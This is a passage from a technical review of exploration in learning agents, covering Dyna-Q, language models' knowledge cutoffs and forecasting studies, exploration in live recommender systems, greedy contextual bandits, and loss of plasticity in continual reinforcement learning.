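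The bonus is a curiosity reward in the sense defined earlier, because it rewards the agent for testing neglected actions whether or not the test helps it reach the goal. Removing it turns Dyna-Q+ into Dyna-Q, which never finds the shortcut. This is weak evidence against Byrnes, because Dyna-Q is a poor stand-in for his mature agent. Its model doesn't include the possibility that walls can open, so no amount of planning could show that a check is worthwhile. The prober in the coin game did not need a bonus because its model included the possibility that the coin could change.

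### Noticing a change and still recovering slowly

Even when an agent encounters a change on its usual path, it may take a long time to adapt. Torrey (2011), in *Lightweight Adaptation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated courier to carry packages between rooms for a reward of 10 per delivery. The courier used a refinement of Dyna that makes the largest corrections first. When Torrey raised the reward to 15, the courier's performance did not drop. When she cut it to 5, performance collapsed, although the best route was the same as before. A courier that started with no knowledge learned the new environment faster than the experienced one adapted to it.

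The collapse happens because the courier overestimates the routes it hasn't tried since the change. After the first delivery that goes worse than expected, it lowers its estimates only along the route it has just taken. Every other route to the same room keeps its old, higher estimate, so the courier tries each in turn, and each falls short. It explores too much here because it treats a change that affects every route as if it affected only one. Torrey's remedy was to delete what the courier had learned about everything except its best route.

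Larger agents with neural networks have a related problem. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) found that two well-known agents that learn world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly to local changes in their environment, as earlier work had found for MuZero. One cause is the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the network keeps training on so that it doesn't forget. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) traces the problem to old records in the buffer that contradict new ones. Its remedy is to delete only the records close to what the agent has just observed, which keeps the rest of the model accurate.

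In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) doubles gravity partway through a simulation of a walking robot that runs on DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. Yang adds a detector that compares the world model's prediction error for each movement with the recent average and adds up the excess until it crosses a threshold. In three runs, the detector fired between 200 and 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarm beforehand. The robot didn't have to explore to detect the change, because gravity affects every step it takes.

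All versions of the robot kept learning from new experience, but their recovery depended on how they handled old data. The version that continued training with a buffer of about 150,000 mostly outdated records had an average score of 256 between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, while the version that kept only the latest 10,000 records scored 459. Deleting old data gave a worse result when gravity was 1.5 times normal. The robot that kept everything returned to its earlier score of about 900, while the one that discarded its records levelled off at about 716. Yang used one walking task and one trained starting point, so the exact figures may not carry over to other robots.

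### Language models after the cutoff

A large language model's weights also encode expectations about the world, such as who holds an office or how much a company usually earns. The training text stops at a cutoff date and developers usually freeze the weights, so the weights don't reflect later changes, even those the model encounters in use.

The loss is easiest to see when a model has to recall a fact. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) first used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts to estimate when each model's knowledge runs out. It then tested four models, without documents or web access, on the earnings per share of 50 large American companies in particular quarters. Answers counted as correct if they were within five cents or 10 per cent of the true figure, whichever was larger. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, was right on 87.33 per cent of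 questions about results published before its knowledge began to decline, and on 31.33 per cent of questions about results published after its knowledge had reached its low point. The correct answers after that point are probably guesses from earlier quarters, since many companies' earnings change slowly.

Li and colleagues also tested forecasting on the same companies and quarters. This time the models received the last four quarters of published financial data, earnings from the same quarter a year before, and the company's own commentary and guidance. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered the same questions as a control, so that harder questions wouldn't be mistaken for a decline in the model.

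| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Change in recall, net of control | Forecast error before | Forecast error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.33% | 31.33% | −46.67 points | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.67% | 25.33% | −16.33 points | 0.14% | 0.32% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 40.33% | 29.67% | −0.67 points | 0.16% | 0.32% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.67% | 13.67% | −3.00 points | 0.16% | 0.31% |

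Forecast errors, measured as a percentage of the share price, roughly doubled for every model. The control's errors also grew, as did those of simple formulas based on past earnings, so the later quarters were harder to forecast in general. Relative to the control, no model's forecast error rose significantly. Luna's share of forecasts close to the true figure, a secondary measure, fell 12.33 points more than the control's, but this was one result among many tests. In recall, only Sol and Luna fell significantly relative to the control. Haiku and Qwen3.8 had less room to fall because they recalled less to begin with.

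Other studies of recall find a less abrupt decline. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events and found stable accuracy for 2015 to 2022, then a marked drop and more refusals for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that recall of medical guidelines declined roughly linearly with year of publication, with no sharp fall at the cutoff. It attributes this to newer guidelines appearing less often in the training text than ones doctors have cited for years. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs inside a single model because developers add knowledge at different stages of training, so a model can be out of date about events from before its official cutoff.

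### Forecasting the news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that models also get worse at prediction. The study used a language model to write 16,783 true/false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024, on topics such as the starting price range of a new phone. Without access to articles, the tested models' average accuracy fell from 64.68 to 50.74 per cent on the true/false questions, where guessing gives 50, and from 58.30 to 51.69 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25.

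GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, averaged 66.76 per cent on multiple-choice questions in 2022, 56.36 in 2023 and 51.63 in 2024. In each question format, the decline was steeper after the cutoff for three of the five models with a known cutoff.

These figures combine the effect of outdated knowledge with the loss of hindsight. A model may have read the answers to questions about events before its cutoff, so its "predictions" of them may be partly memory, an advantage no forecaster should have. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as errors, which pushed two models' scores below the level of guessing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that questions written from news articles favour things that happened, and that a model can exploit their wording without reasoning about the future.

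*FOReCAst* (2025) avoids some of this by testing models on events after their training, and it found no systematic decline as the events moved further from the cutoff. For example, it compared how GPT-2, whose training text ends in 2017, did on events in 2018 and 2020. Together with the earnings forecasts, this suggests that as a model ages, its factual knowledge deteriorates much faster than its ability to reason about the facts it receives.

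Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's context, supplies those facts. Dai and colleagues gave models five articles per question, found by matching words and published at least a day before the event. Recent articles generally raised accuracy, but articles from before a model's own cutoff could make it do worse than having none. Mixtral-8x7B refused to answer 14 to 28 per cent of questions without articles and 3 to 15 per cent with them. Accuracy approached 90 per cent when the models received the article each question came from.

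Even then, most models did somewhat worse on later articles, and with ordinary retrieval the decline was still clear. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations had become outdated and that developers need to keep training them. They may be right, but their experiment has no control like the one for the earnings forecasts, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 evidence gives less reason to expect a large loss once a model has the right documents.

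### Which staleness needs exploration

The decline in language models isn't evidence about the value of a curiosity reward, because these models fall behind when their weights are frozen and new text doesn't reach them. A model trained with a strong curiosity reward would still not know last month's earnings if its weights were frozen afterwards. Dyna-Q, by contrast, updates its model after every step but still misses the shortcut, because none of its experience concerns that part of the maze.

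The two cases differ in who holds the missing information. When a company publishes its results, someone else has already found the information, and the agent only has to read it. Search tools and scheduled retraining (discussed later) can both supply it. Reading can even reveal changes that the agent wouldn't encounter in its own work. Suppose a coding agent relies on a function in a software library. If the library's maintainers remove the function, the agent's program crashes and it learns of the change at once. If they add a faster alternative, the old program still runs, and the agent may go on using it for years. But the release notes describe the new function, so the agent would learn of it by checking them regularly or by having an operator put them in its context.

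An agent needs to explore when its usual actions don't reveal a change and nobody else has recorded it. If the agent never takes action $a$ in situation $s$, its own data contain nothing about $p(\cdot|s,a)$, however much it collects. Data from someone who took the action in a similar enough situation can fill the gap. Otherwise, the information doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, if a supplier refused a lower price last year, there is no document the agent can check to see whether the supplier would accept it now, so it has to make the offer to find out.

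Even a slight doubt about an old belief can make such a test worthwhile. Suppose the laundry robot's model shows a locked door on a route that would save two minutes a day, and trying the handle takes one minute. If the robot has 100 days of work left and estimates a 1 per cent chance that the owner has since unlocked the door for good, trying the handle saves two minutes on average, twice the time it takes. A robot that plans like Dyna-Q treats that chance as zero and never tries the handle.

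## What live recommender systems lose without exploration

Most of the evidence so far comes from coin games, mazes and simulated robots. Recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video, post or product a person sees, are closer to a field trial. They keep learning after deployment and have explored on real users for years, and some companies that run them have measured the benefits and drawbacks of exploring.

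### Learning only from what the system showed

In a recommender system, an action is showing someone an item, and the reward is the person's response, such as watching a video to the end. The system gets no response to items it didn't show. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer, calls this a feedback loop because the system learns from users' reactions to its own output.

Suppose a system estimates that 2 per cent of viewers would enjoy a new pottery video and 5 per cent would enjoy a cooking video, so it shows only the cooking video. If 8 per cent would actually enjoy the pottery video, the system can't correct its estimate however often it updates its network, because it never shows that video. Dyna-Q never found the opened shortcut for the same reason.

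The loop is not fully closed, since people also reach items through search and browsing. A few may find the pottery video without a recommendation, and their reactions would give the system some evidence about it.

The loop may also narrow what people want. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models how quickly a user's interests become extreme as they shift in response to what the system shows. In the model, a system that predicted tastes perfectly often made interests extreme quickly. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a pool of candidate items that grew at least linearly. These results are theoretical, and the model assumes that users and items are independent of one another. It also depends on users' interests, which nobody can observe directly.

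### Why an ordinary test misses the benefit

Companies usually test a change to a recommender system with an A/B test. They split users at random into two groups, give one group the new version, and compare how the groups behave. This works badly for exploration, because exploring can worsen recommendations for the group that does it, while both groups benefit from what the system learns.

Suppose exploration takes one minute of enjoyable viewing a week from each user who receives it, but giving it to every user would uncover enough good videos to add three minutes a week for everyone. The company tests it on one user in 20. The videos this group uncovers go into the shared catalogue, so both groups gain the same amount, about nine seconds a week if discoveries grow in proportion to exploration. The test therefore measures only the one-minute loss, although giving exploration to everyone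 would leave each user with a net gain of two minutes a week.

Tests that remove exploration go wrong in the same way. A small group of users who stop exploring keep the minute they would have lost to it and still get videos that other users uncovered, so stopping looks like an improvement. The capability cost defined earlier avoids this problem only if the copy that stops exploring can't use what the exploring copy finds.

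### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

Engineers can split the videos as well as the users, so that the benefit of exploration stays with the group that was shown the exploratory recommendations. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a test that randomly divided roughly ten million recently uploaded videos into ten slices and showed each slice only to its own share of users. If more videos become established in one slice than in another, the difference comes from how the system explored within each slice.

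In the experiment, 6 per cent of user traffic explored one slice. The number of videos in circulation grew, and overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent. If engagement means viewing time, the drop is about two seconds per hour watched.

Google also used a split of users and videos to test a better way of exploring. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, start from the observation that a recommender normally looks for the best video for each user. If one popular video comes out best for everybody, a niche video may never reach the people who would like it most. Their system therefore also checks whether a user is a suitable audience for a new video. It drops the video from that user's candidates if

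$$p(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{user}, \text{video}) < \mu - 2\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated share of viewers the video satisfies and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate.

The rule becomes stricter as evidence builds up. Suppose 40 per cent of a video's viewers have been satisfied, and the system started with no expectation of that figure. After ten showings, the rule excludes only users whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below about 14 per cent, so nearly anyone may see the video. The cutoff rises to about 31 per cent after 100 showings and 37 per cent after 1,000.

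In live tests on a short-video platform, the system showed 20 per cent fewer exploratory videos, yet the stock of videos available to recommend grew by 10 per cent. Satisfaction with the explored videos rose by 50 per cent on one measure and 40 per cent on another. So some of the apparent harm from exploration came from showing new videos to the wrong people. But both versions of the system explored, so the tests don't measure what the platform would lose by stopping.

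A larger catalogue is valuable only if it eventually improves what users see. Google first measured how exploration enlarges the catalogue, then how a larger catalogue affects users over the long term.

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has tested the effect on users more directly. According to *PinEqualizer* (2026), splitting the catalogue misrepresents users' experience, because people in an experiment covering a few per cent of the catalogue see only that part. The smaller catalogue itself makes the service worse, which limits how many experiments can run at once.

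Pinterest instead withheld fresh content from one group of users for a long period. It removed the same amount of content, chosen at random, from the comparison group so that a difference in catalogue size could not explain any harm to the first group. Over the long term, exploration's benefit to user retention outweighed its short-term drawbacks.

Of these experiments, Pinterest's holdout comes closest to testing what happens when exploration stops, but it withheld what exploration found from one group of users while the system kept exploring. A recommender that had stopped exploring could still show new items if it predicted from their subject or creator that users would like them, so its users might lose less than the holdout group did. On the other hand, the holdout group still had a system trained on everyone else's reactions, which would cover a narrower range of items if the whole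 platform stopped exploring.

### Exploring a person's interests

When exploration teaches the recommender about the user rather than the video, most of the benefit goes to that user, and an ordinary A/B test can detect it. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran such tests on a Google platform with billions of users, using a reinforcement learning recommender that chose from ten million items.

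Researchers compared several ways of making a recommender system explore more. One rewarded the system during training for spreading its choices more evenly, which made them more random. Another multiplied the reward by four whenever a user enjoyed an item on a topic they hadn't touched in the past seven days. A third combined this bonus with a marker on those items in the user's history, so that the system could respond to them.

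In the table, accuracy measures how well the system picks items that the user later chooses, and diversity is the share of pairs of recommended items that differ in topic. The surprise score rises as the system recommends more items that are new in topic and that the user enjoys. These three columns come from recorded data, and the last column comes from live tests.

| Version | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Enjoyed surprises | Users' enjoyment in live tests |
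|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (comparison) |
| More random choices | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Bonus for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Better |
| Bonus plus marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 | Better than with the bonus alone |

Randomness and the bonus raised diversity by almost the same amount, but only the bonus improved users' experience. During the six-week test of the bonus, users interacted with a wider range of topics than those in the comparison group, and the gap widened over time. Adding the marker also made people return on more days. It turned more casual users (those active on one to four days in a fortnight) into core users than the bonus alone did.

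The bonus is a form of curiosity reward. Unlike the curiosity rewards that worry Byrnes, it rewards only surprises that the user enjoys, so the system can't get it by showing strange videos that people skip.

Some of the gain may come from variety rather than discovery. In the training data, 19 per cent of choices qualified for the bonus under the seven-day rule, but only 12 per cent did with a one-year window. More than a third of the qualifying choices were therefore on topics that the user had watched in the past year but not in the past week.

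The result is evidence against removing a curiosity reward from a deployed system that benefits from one. It is only limited evidence against Byrnes's claim about a mature general agent, because his agent would plan its own information-seeking, while the recommender chose items by a single learned rule and its designers had to set how much it explored. The original system also already picked some suggestions at random, so the tests measure the value of extra exploration, not what the system would lose without any.

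### When varied users do the exploring

A greedy system always picks whatever looks best on its current estimates. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that a greedy system can sometimes learn as well as one that explores on purpose, because differences between its users give it the varied data that exploration would.

They study a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees some facts about each user before choosing. Suppose a site has two videos, and each user has a taste for sport, $x$, between −1 and 1. Each video's appeal is some unknown multiple of $x$. Whatever multiples the site estimates, it shows one video to people who like sport and the other to people who don't. Both videos keep getting viewers, so the site keeps correcting its estimates of both.

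Now suppose each video also has a basic appeal that is the same for everyone. If the site estimates the first video's appeal as $0.5 + 0.1x$ and the second's as $0.2 + 0.1x$, it never shows anyone the second. If the second video's basic appeal is actually 0.7, the site will never get the data to correct its estimate.

Bastani and colleagues call the condition that separates these cases covariate diversity. However the current estimates divide users between the two options, each option must still get a sizeable share of them, and the users it gets must vary in every characteristic that affects the reward. Formally, there must be a positive constant $\lambda_0$ such that

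$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbb{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Here $X$ lists a user's characteristics, and $u$ is the difference between the system's estimated weights for the two options. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ keeps only the users who would get the first option, and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much their characteristics vary in the direction where they vary least.

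If the condition holds, each option gets at least a fixed share of users at every step, however wrong the estimates are. The greedy system's regret relative to a system that knows the true weights then grows only like $\log T$, the best achievable rate. The proof covers two options. With more options or noisier rewards, a greedy system is more likely to drop a good option early and never return to it.

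Simulations with two options and 10,000 users per run agreed with the theory. When the condition held, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret of all the methods, including Thompson sampling. When each option had a basic appeal of its own, the greedy algorithm succeeded in many runs but did very poorly on average because it stayed on the wrong option in others.

Bastani and colleagues also tested an algorithm that starts greedy and switches to deliberate exploration if the data on any option are not becoming varied enough. It never switched when the condition held. When the condition did not hold, the algorithm switched in 69 of 1,000 runs if the competing methods had accurate prior information, and in 139 if they did not. It had the lowest average regret in both cases, so most runs didn't need deliberate exploration even when the guarantee didn't apply.

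On medical data, greedy did best on two datasets and got stuck on a third. On a fourth, about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it did best even though it never gave anyone a high dose. Very few patients needed one, so learning when to prescribe it lost more reward than it gained over the number of patients available. With more patients, the exploring methods would have overtaken greedy. Greedy would also have done badly if mistakes with high-dose patients had counted more than other mistakes.

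Bastani and colleagues also cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford on 524 public datasets, in which greedy beat a wide range of methods on more than 400. The correct answers in these classification tasks stay the same, and the theory also assumes that the options' true weights never change. Varied users might still help in a changing world, because they would keep giving the system new data on both options, but the system would have to rely less on old data.

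Large recommenders fail the condition for a different reason. Their users are varied, but the system chooses among millions of items and often underestimates the basic appeal of new ones. The greedy result fits a choice between two page layouts, each of which suits some visitors, much better than it fits a catalogue of videos.

### What carries over to a general-purpose agent

The feedback loop applies to any agent that learns from the results of its own choices, whether it recommends videos or carries laundry. The problem with A/B tests also applies if a developer runs many copies of an agent and pools what they learn, because a few copies that stopped exploring would look better than the rest while benefiting from the others' discoveries. A varied workload could reduce a general agent's need for deliberate exploration, provided that the tasks keep leading it to use each of its methods.

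Other features of recommenders are harder to reproduce in a general agent. A platform with billions of users can spread exploration so thinly that each person hardly notices it, and one person's reaction to a video helps the system serve many others. A general agent's discoveries help other users only when they apply elsewhere. If one household robot finds a better way to grip a mug, every robot of the same model can use it, but learning that a door in one house is now unlocked helps only that household.

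Mistakes also usually do little harm, since most viewers can skip a dull video in seconds. Even so, *UnifiedRL* (2024) reports that excessive exploration, including unusual choices, noticeably harms users' experience and can drive some away. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user has a point beyond which more exploration no longer helps and may reduce engagement. In *Where to Explore*, Chen and Hegde (2025) placed exploratory items in the parts of a television streaming service's page where viewers engaged least, so that a poor suggestion displaced less engagement. An agent that sends emails or spends money would need a similar way to tell where a mistake does little harm, and it could not undo some of its mistakes.

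A busy video platform also gets feedback quickly, and a new video's estimated satisfaction rate changes most during its first few hundred showings. A research agent that tries an unusual material for a solar cell may wait months for one result, and it may not be able to tell whether the material or the manufacturing caused a failure. It learns far less from each experiment than a recommender learns for the same lost reward, so the small loss from exploring on a video platform is a poor guide to how much a research agent would lose by exploring.

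## Loss of plasticity and its link to exploration

Exploring helps an agent only if the agent can learn from what it finds. A recommender that shows a new video to the right viewers gains little if its network no longer adjusts to their reactions. Long training can reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data.

Neural networks are prone to losing plasticity, becoming less able to learn new things, like someone who moves abroad and can't pick up the new language. They are also prone to forgetting what they have already learned, as if that person could no longer speak their first language. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

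### Learning the 2,000th task

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They gave a network a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 images it hadn't seen. The score covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't lower it. Late pairs were no harder than early ones, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

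The networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly on early tasks. In an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, so the error rate more than doubled. By then the six-layer network did about as well as a linear model.

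In a second experiment, a network learned to sort pictures into five categories, and the experimenters then added five more at a time until there were 100. At each stage, they compared it with a new network that learned the same categories from scratch. The experienced network was ahead until it had 40 categories, then fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. It had kept training on all the old pictures, which largely rules out forgetting as an explanation.

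### An ant on a changing floor

In reinforcement learning, a network's training data change even when the world doesn't, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards by controlling its eight joints. Every 2 million steps they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the robot had to relearn how to walk. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that engineers use for robots and developers use to train language models on human feedback.

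The ant did well until the friction first changed, and then got worse with each new change. Other versions of the algorithm, described below, performed worse after each change but then recovered.

The ant also failed when friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. Its reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Dohare and colleagues point out that experiments like this usually stop at 3 million steps, too early to show the collapse. They attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, since the ant lost a good way of walking and then couldn't learn one again.

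### What changes inside the network

A new network starts with small random weights. Dohare and colleagues argue that these weights must have some property that makes learning easy, because the weights are the only part of the learner that differs between the first task and the 2,000th. They found three changes that accompany the loss of plasticity.

One change linked to loss of plasticity is that units, the network's simple computing elements, go dormant. In the most common design, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If this happens for every input, the training signal that would adjust the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so the unit can stay dormant indefinitely. In a series of 800 tasks built from images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units went dormant at one learning rate.

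Weights also grow during training, and large weights can make the error harder to reduce, because a learning rate that suits one direction is then too large or too small for another. Large weights can also be slow to change, because Adam, a popular optimizer (the rule that turns training signals into weight changes), moves each weight by a limited amount per update. A change of 0.001 is 1 per cent of a weight of 0.1 but only 0.01 per cent of a weight of 10.

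The third change is that units come to duplicate one another. Researchers measure this with the effective rank of a layer,

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the relative strength of the $k$th independent pattern in the units' outputs. If 100 patterns are equally strong, the effective rank is 100, and if one pattern accounts for everything, it is 1. A network with a low effective rank starts its next task with few distinct features to build on.

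Lewandowski and colleagues have proposed another explanation, based on curvature. Training moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the network's error, and curvature describes how the slope changes from place to place. They suggest that a network loses plasticity when the surface curves in fewer and fewer directions. Moving the weights in a flat direction doesn't change the error, so the network has fewer ways to improve.

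All of these changes tend to appear as plasticity declines, but none measures it reliably. Dropout, a common technique that randomly silences units during training, worsened the loss of plasticity in the digit experiment without worsening any of the three measures. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network can have nearly the highest possible effective rank and still be unable to learn a particular task. In one of their constructions with 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98, yet training makes no progress at any learning rate because the task depends on a distinction that the network's features miss. On the same task, a sufficiently wide network with fresh random weights would very probably remove most of the error in a single step.

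### Replacing little-used units

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps giving the network some of the randomness it started with. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, sets random weights once and then only adjusts them. Continual backpropagation also does the following at each update:

1. It updates a utility score for every unit $i$ from the size of the unit's output $h_i$ and of its outgoing weights $w_{ik}$:
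$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$
2. It looks at the units that are older than a set age and, when a replacement is due, picks the one with the lowest score.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

A dormant unit has an output of zero, so its score shrinks by 1 per cent per update and it soon becomes a candidate for replacement. The new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Its score therefore also starts at zero, and the minimum age stops the algorithm from replacing it again at once. Replacement is rare. In the experiment with 100 categories, the algorithm replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

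With this change, the network kept its ability to learn throughout a sequence of 5,000 pairs of ImageNet categories. On the 5,000th pair, its final accuracy was only slightly higher than a new network's, but it reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the images, while a new network needed about 125. The ant kept adapting to new floors with little or no loss of plasticity when the experimenters combined the method with a little L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights.

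L2 regularization also worked on its own in many cases, as did Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights slightly and adds a little random noise. But an L2 penalty strong enough to keep the ant's performance from deteriorating also kept the network's weights so small that the ant got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Several standard techniques worsened the loss of plasticity. For example, Adam, the default optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, left about 60 per cent of units dormant in the digit experiment.

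Continual backpropagation does nothing to prevent forgetting. Its utility score reflects only current data, so the algorithm could replace a unit that matters for a skill the agent hasn't used lately.

### Whether stopping exploration causes the loss

How stopping exploration affects an agent's plasticity depends on whether developers then freeze its weights, let it keep learning, or freeze the weights and resume training later.

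A network with frozen weights can't lose plasticity, so switching off its curiosity reward or exploration noise can't cause that loss. Freezing can also protect a skill. If the experimenters had frozen the ant's weights after 3 million steps on the constant floor, the ant would have kept the way of walking that it later lost.

Suppose instead that the agent keeps learning but stops exploring, as a version of Byrnes's mature agent might if its planned information-seeking failed. The ImageNet experiment involved no exploration, because the network didn't choose its pictures, and the network still lost plasticity. An agent therefore doesn't have to stop exploring to lose plasticity.

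A steady supply of new material didn't protect the network either, even though it saw a new pair of categories 2,000 times in a row. Keeping the weights small or adding randomness to them helped. A curiosity reward does neither directly, because it changes what data the agent collects. An agent that keeps seeking novelty may even put its network through more changes, and Dohare and colleagues find that the damage accumulates over many tasks. They didn't test a curiosity reward, so its net effect on plasticity remains unknown. Byrnes's agent would go on learning whether or not its designers left the drive on, so it would need some protection against the loss in either case.

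### How shrinking noise destabilizes learning

Exploration noise has a more direct link to plasticity, at least for PPO. In the preprint *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose exploration noise follows a bell curve around the intended movement $\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. Training usually adjusts both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. As the agent improves, random variation loses it more reward than it gains, so $\sigma$ tends to shrink, sometimes too early, and the agent then stops exploring even though no one has switched the noise off.

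PPO learns by making actions that turned out better than expected more likely. To do so it uses the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability. For a single joint, this logarithm is

$$\log \pi(a) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{a term that does not depend on } \mu.$$

For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-density of an action $a$ has slope $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$ and curvature $-1/\sigma^2$ with respect to $\mu$. A typical action lies about $\sigma$ away from $\mu$, so the size of a typical slope is about $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the size of the slope rises from 5 to 50 and the size of the curvature from 25 to 2,500. A small shift in the mean of a narrow policy therefore greatly changes how likely any recorded action is.

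Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same thing happens to a whole network trained with PPO. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the average size of the gradient (the slope with respect to all the weights) grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$, and the sharpness (the curvature in the most sharply curved direction) grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. Sharpness limits the learning rate at which training is stable. On a bowl-shaped surface with curvature $c$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the bottom by $1-\eta c$, so if $\eta$ is greater than $2/c$, each step overshoots by more than the last. When $\sigma$ shrinks tenfold, the largest stable learning rate therefore shrinks about a hundredfold.

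The curvature also becomes concentrated in fewer directions. The proof shows that their number is at most the number of joints times the number of recorded steps in a batch. For an ant with eight joints and a batch of, say, 128 steps, the limit is 1,024 directions in a policy network with almost 100,000 weights. The surface becomes extremely steep in a few directions and nearly flat by comparison in the rest, which matches Lewandowski's account of lost plasticity. But for the robot arm described below, the limit exceeds the number of weights in the network, so it doesn't restrict the number of directions.

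Smaller movements may also make smaller differences to reward, which would shrink the gradient and could cancel the effect. The proof assumes that this doesn't happen, using a ratio that compares PPO's gradient with the slope above. Grieco and colleagues estimated the ratio while training a simulated arm, and it neither fell close to zero nor grew very large.

Grieco and colleagues also tested the predicted growth of the gradient and sharpness directly. They reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 rounds of training, so that it changed much faster than anything else in the network, and repeated the run 30 times. The gradient grew as $\sigma^{-1.24}$ on average and the sharpness as $\sigma^{-2.20}$, both close to the predictions. But over the ten cycles, the fitted sharpness at the same value of $\sigma$ rose about ninefold. They acknowledge that other factors contribute.

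### The ant with matched noise

Grieco and colleagues then returned to the ant with changing friction and recorded $\sigma$ as it trained, which the original study hadn't reported. Reward collapsed where $\sigma$ did, and the remedies that worked also kept $\sigma$ from collapsing. To test whether the noise itself mattered, they ran two further versions of standard PPO. In one, they made $\sigma$ follow the path it had taken in the L2 ant. In the other, they let $\sigma$ fall towards zero as usual and cut the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

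| Version of the ant | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Reward collapsed after about 4 million steps |
| Adam with adjusted settings | The collapse came later |
| Adjusted Adam and L2 regularization | No collapse |
| Adjusted Adam, L2 and continual backpropagation | No collapse, but 20 per cent less reward than the L2 ant when the noise was off |
| Standard PPO with the L2 ant's $\sigma$ | About the same reward as the L2 ant, with or without noise |
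| Standard PPO with a learning rate that shrank with $\sigma^2$ | No collapse, but reward stuck slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for other methods |

Copying the L2-regularized ant's noise into a network without the L2 penalty had the same effect as the penalty itself. This is good evidence that L2 regularization protected the ant largely by preserving its exploration.

The ant with the shrinking learning rate avoided the collapse, which fits the theory about sharpness, but it didn't adapt well to new floors. It may have varied its movements too little to find a better way of walking. Its learning rate may also have become too small, since a fall in $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 would cut the rate to a hundredth of its original value. Either way, stabilizing the updates was not enough to restore the ability to adapt.

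L2 regularization beat continual backpropagation in Grieco and colleagues' study, reversing the ranking in the original study by Dohare and colleagues. Dohare and colleagues scored the ants with exploration noise on, so the scores depended partly on each ant's noise level. Grieco and colleagues scored the final ants with the noise off, as engineers often deploy them. A plausible reason for the reversal is that the L2 ant had learned better underlying movements but lost more reward to its own noise. The studies also used different minimum ages for replacing a unit (1,000 updates in Grieco and colleagues' study and 10,000 in the original), but Dohare and colleagues had found that this setting made little difference to the ant.

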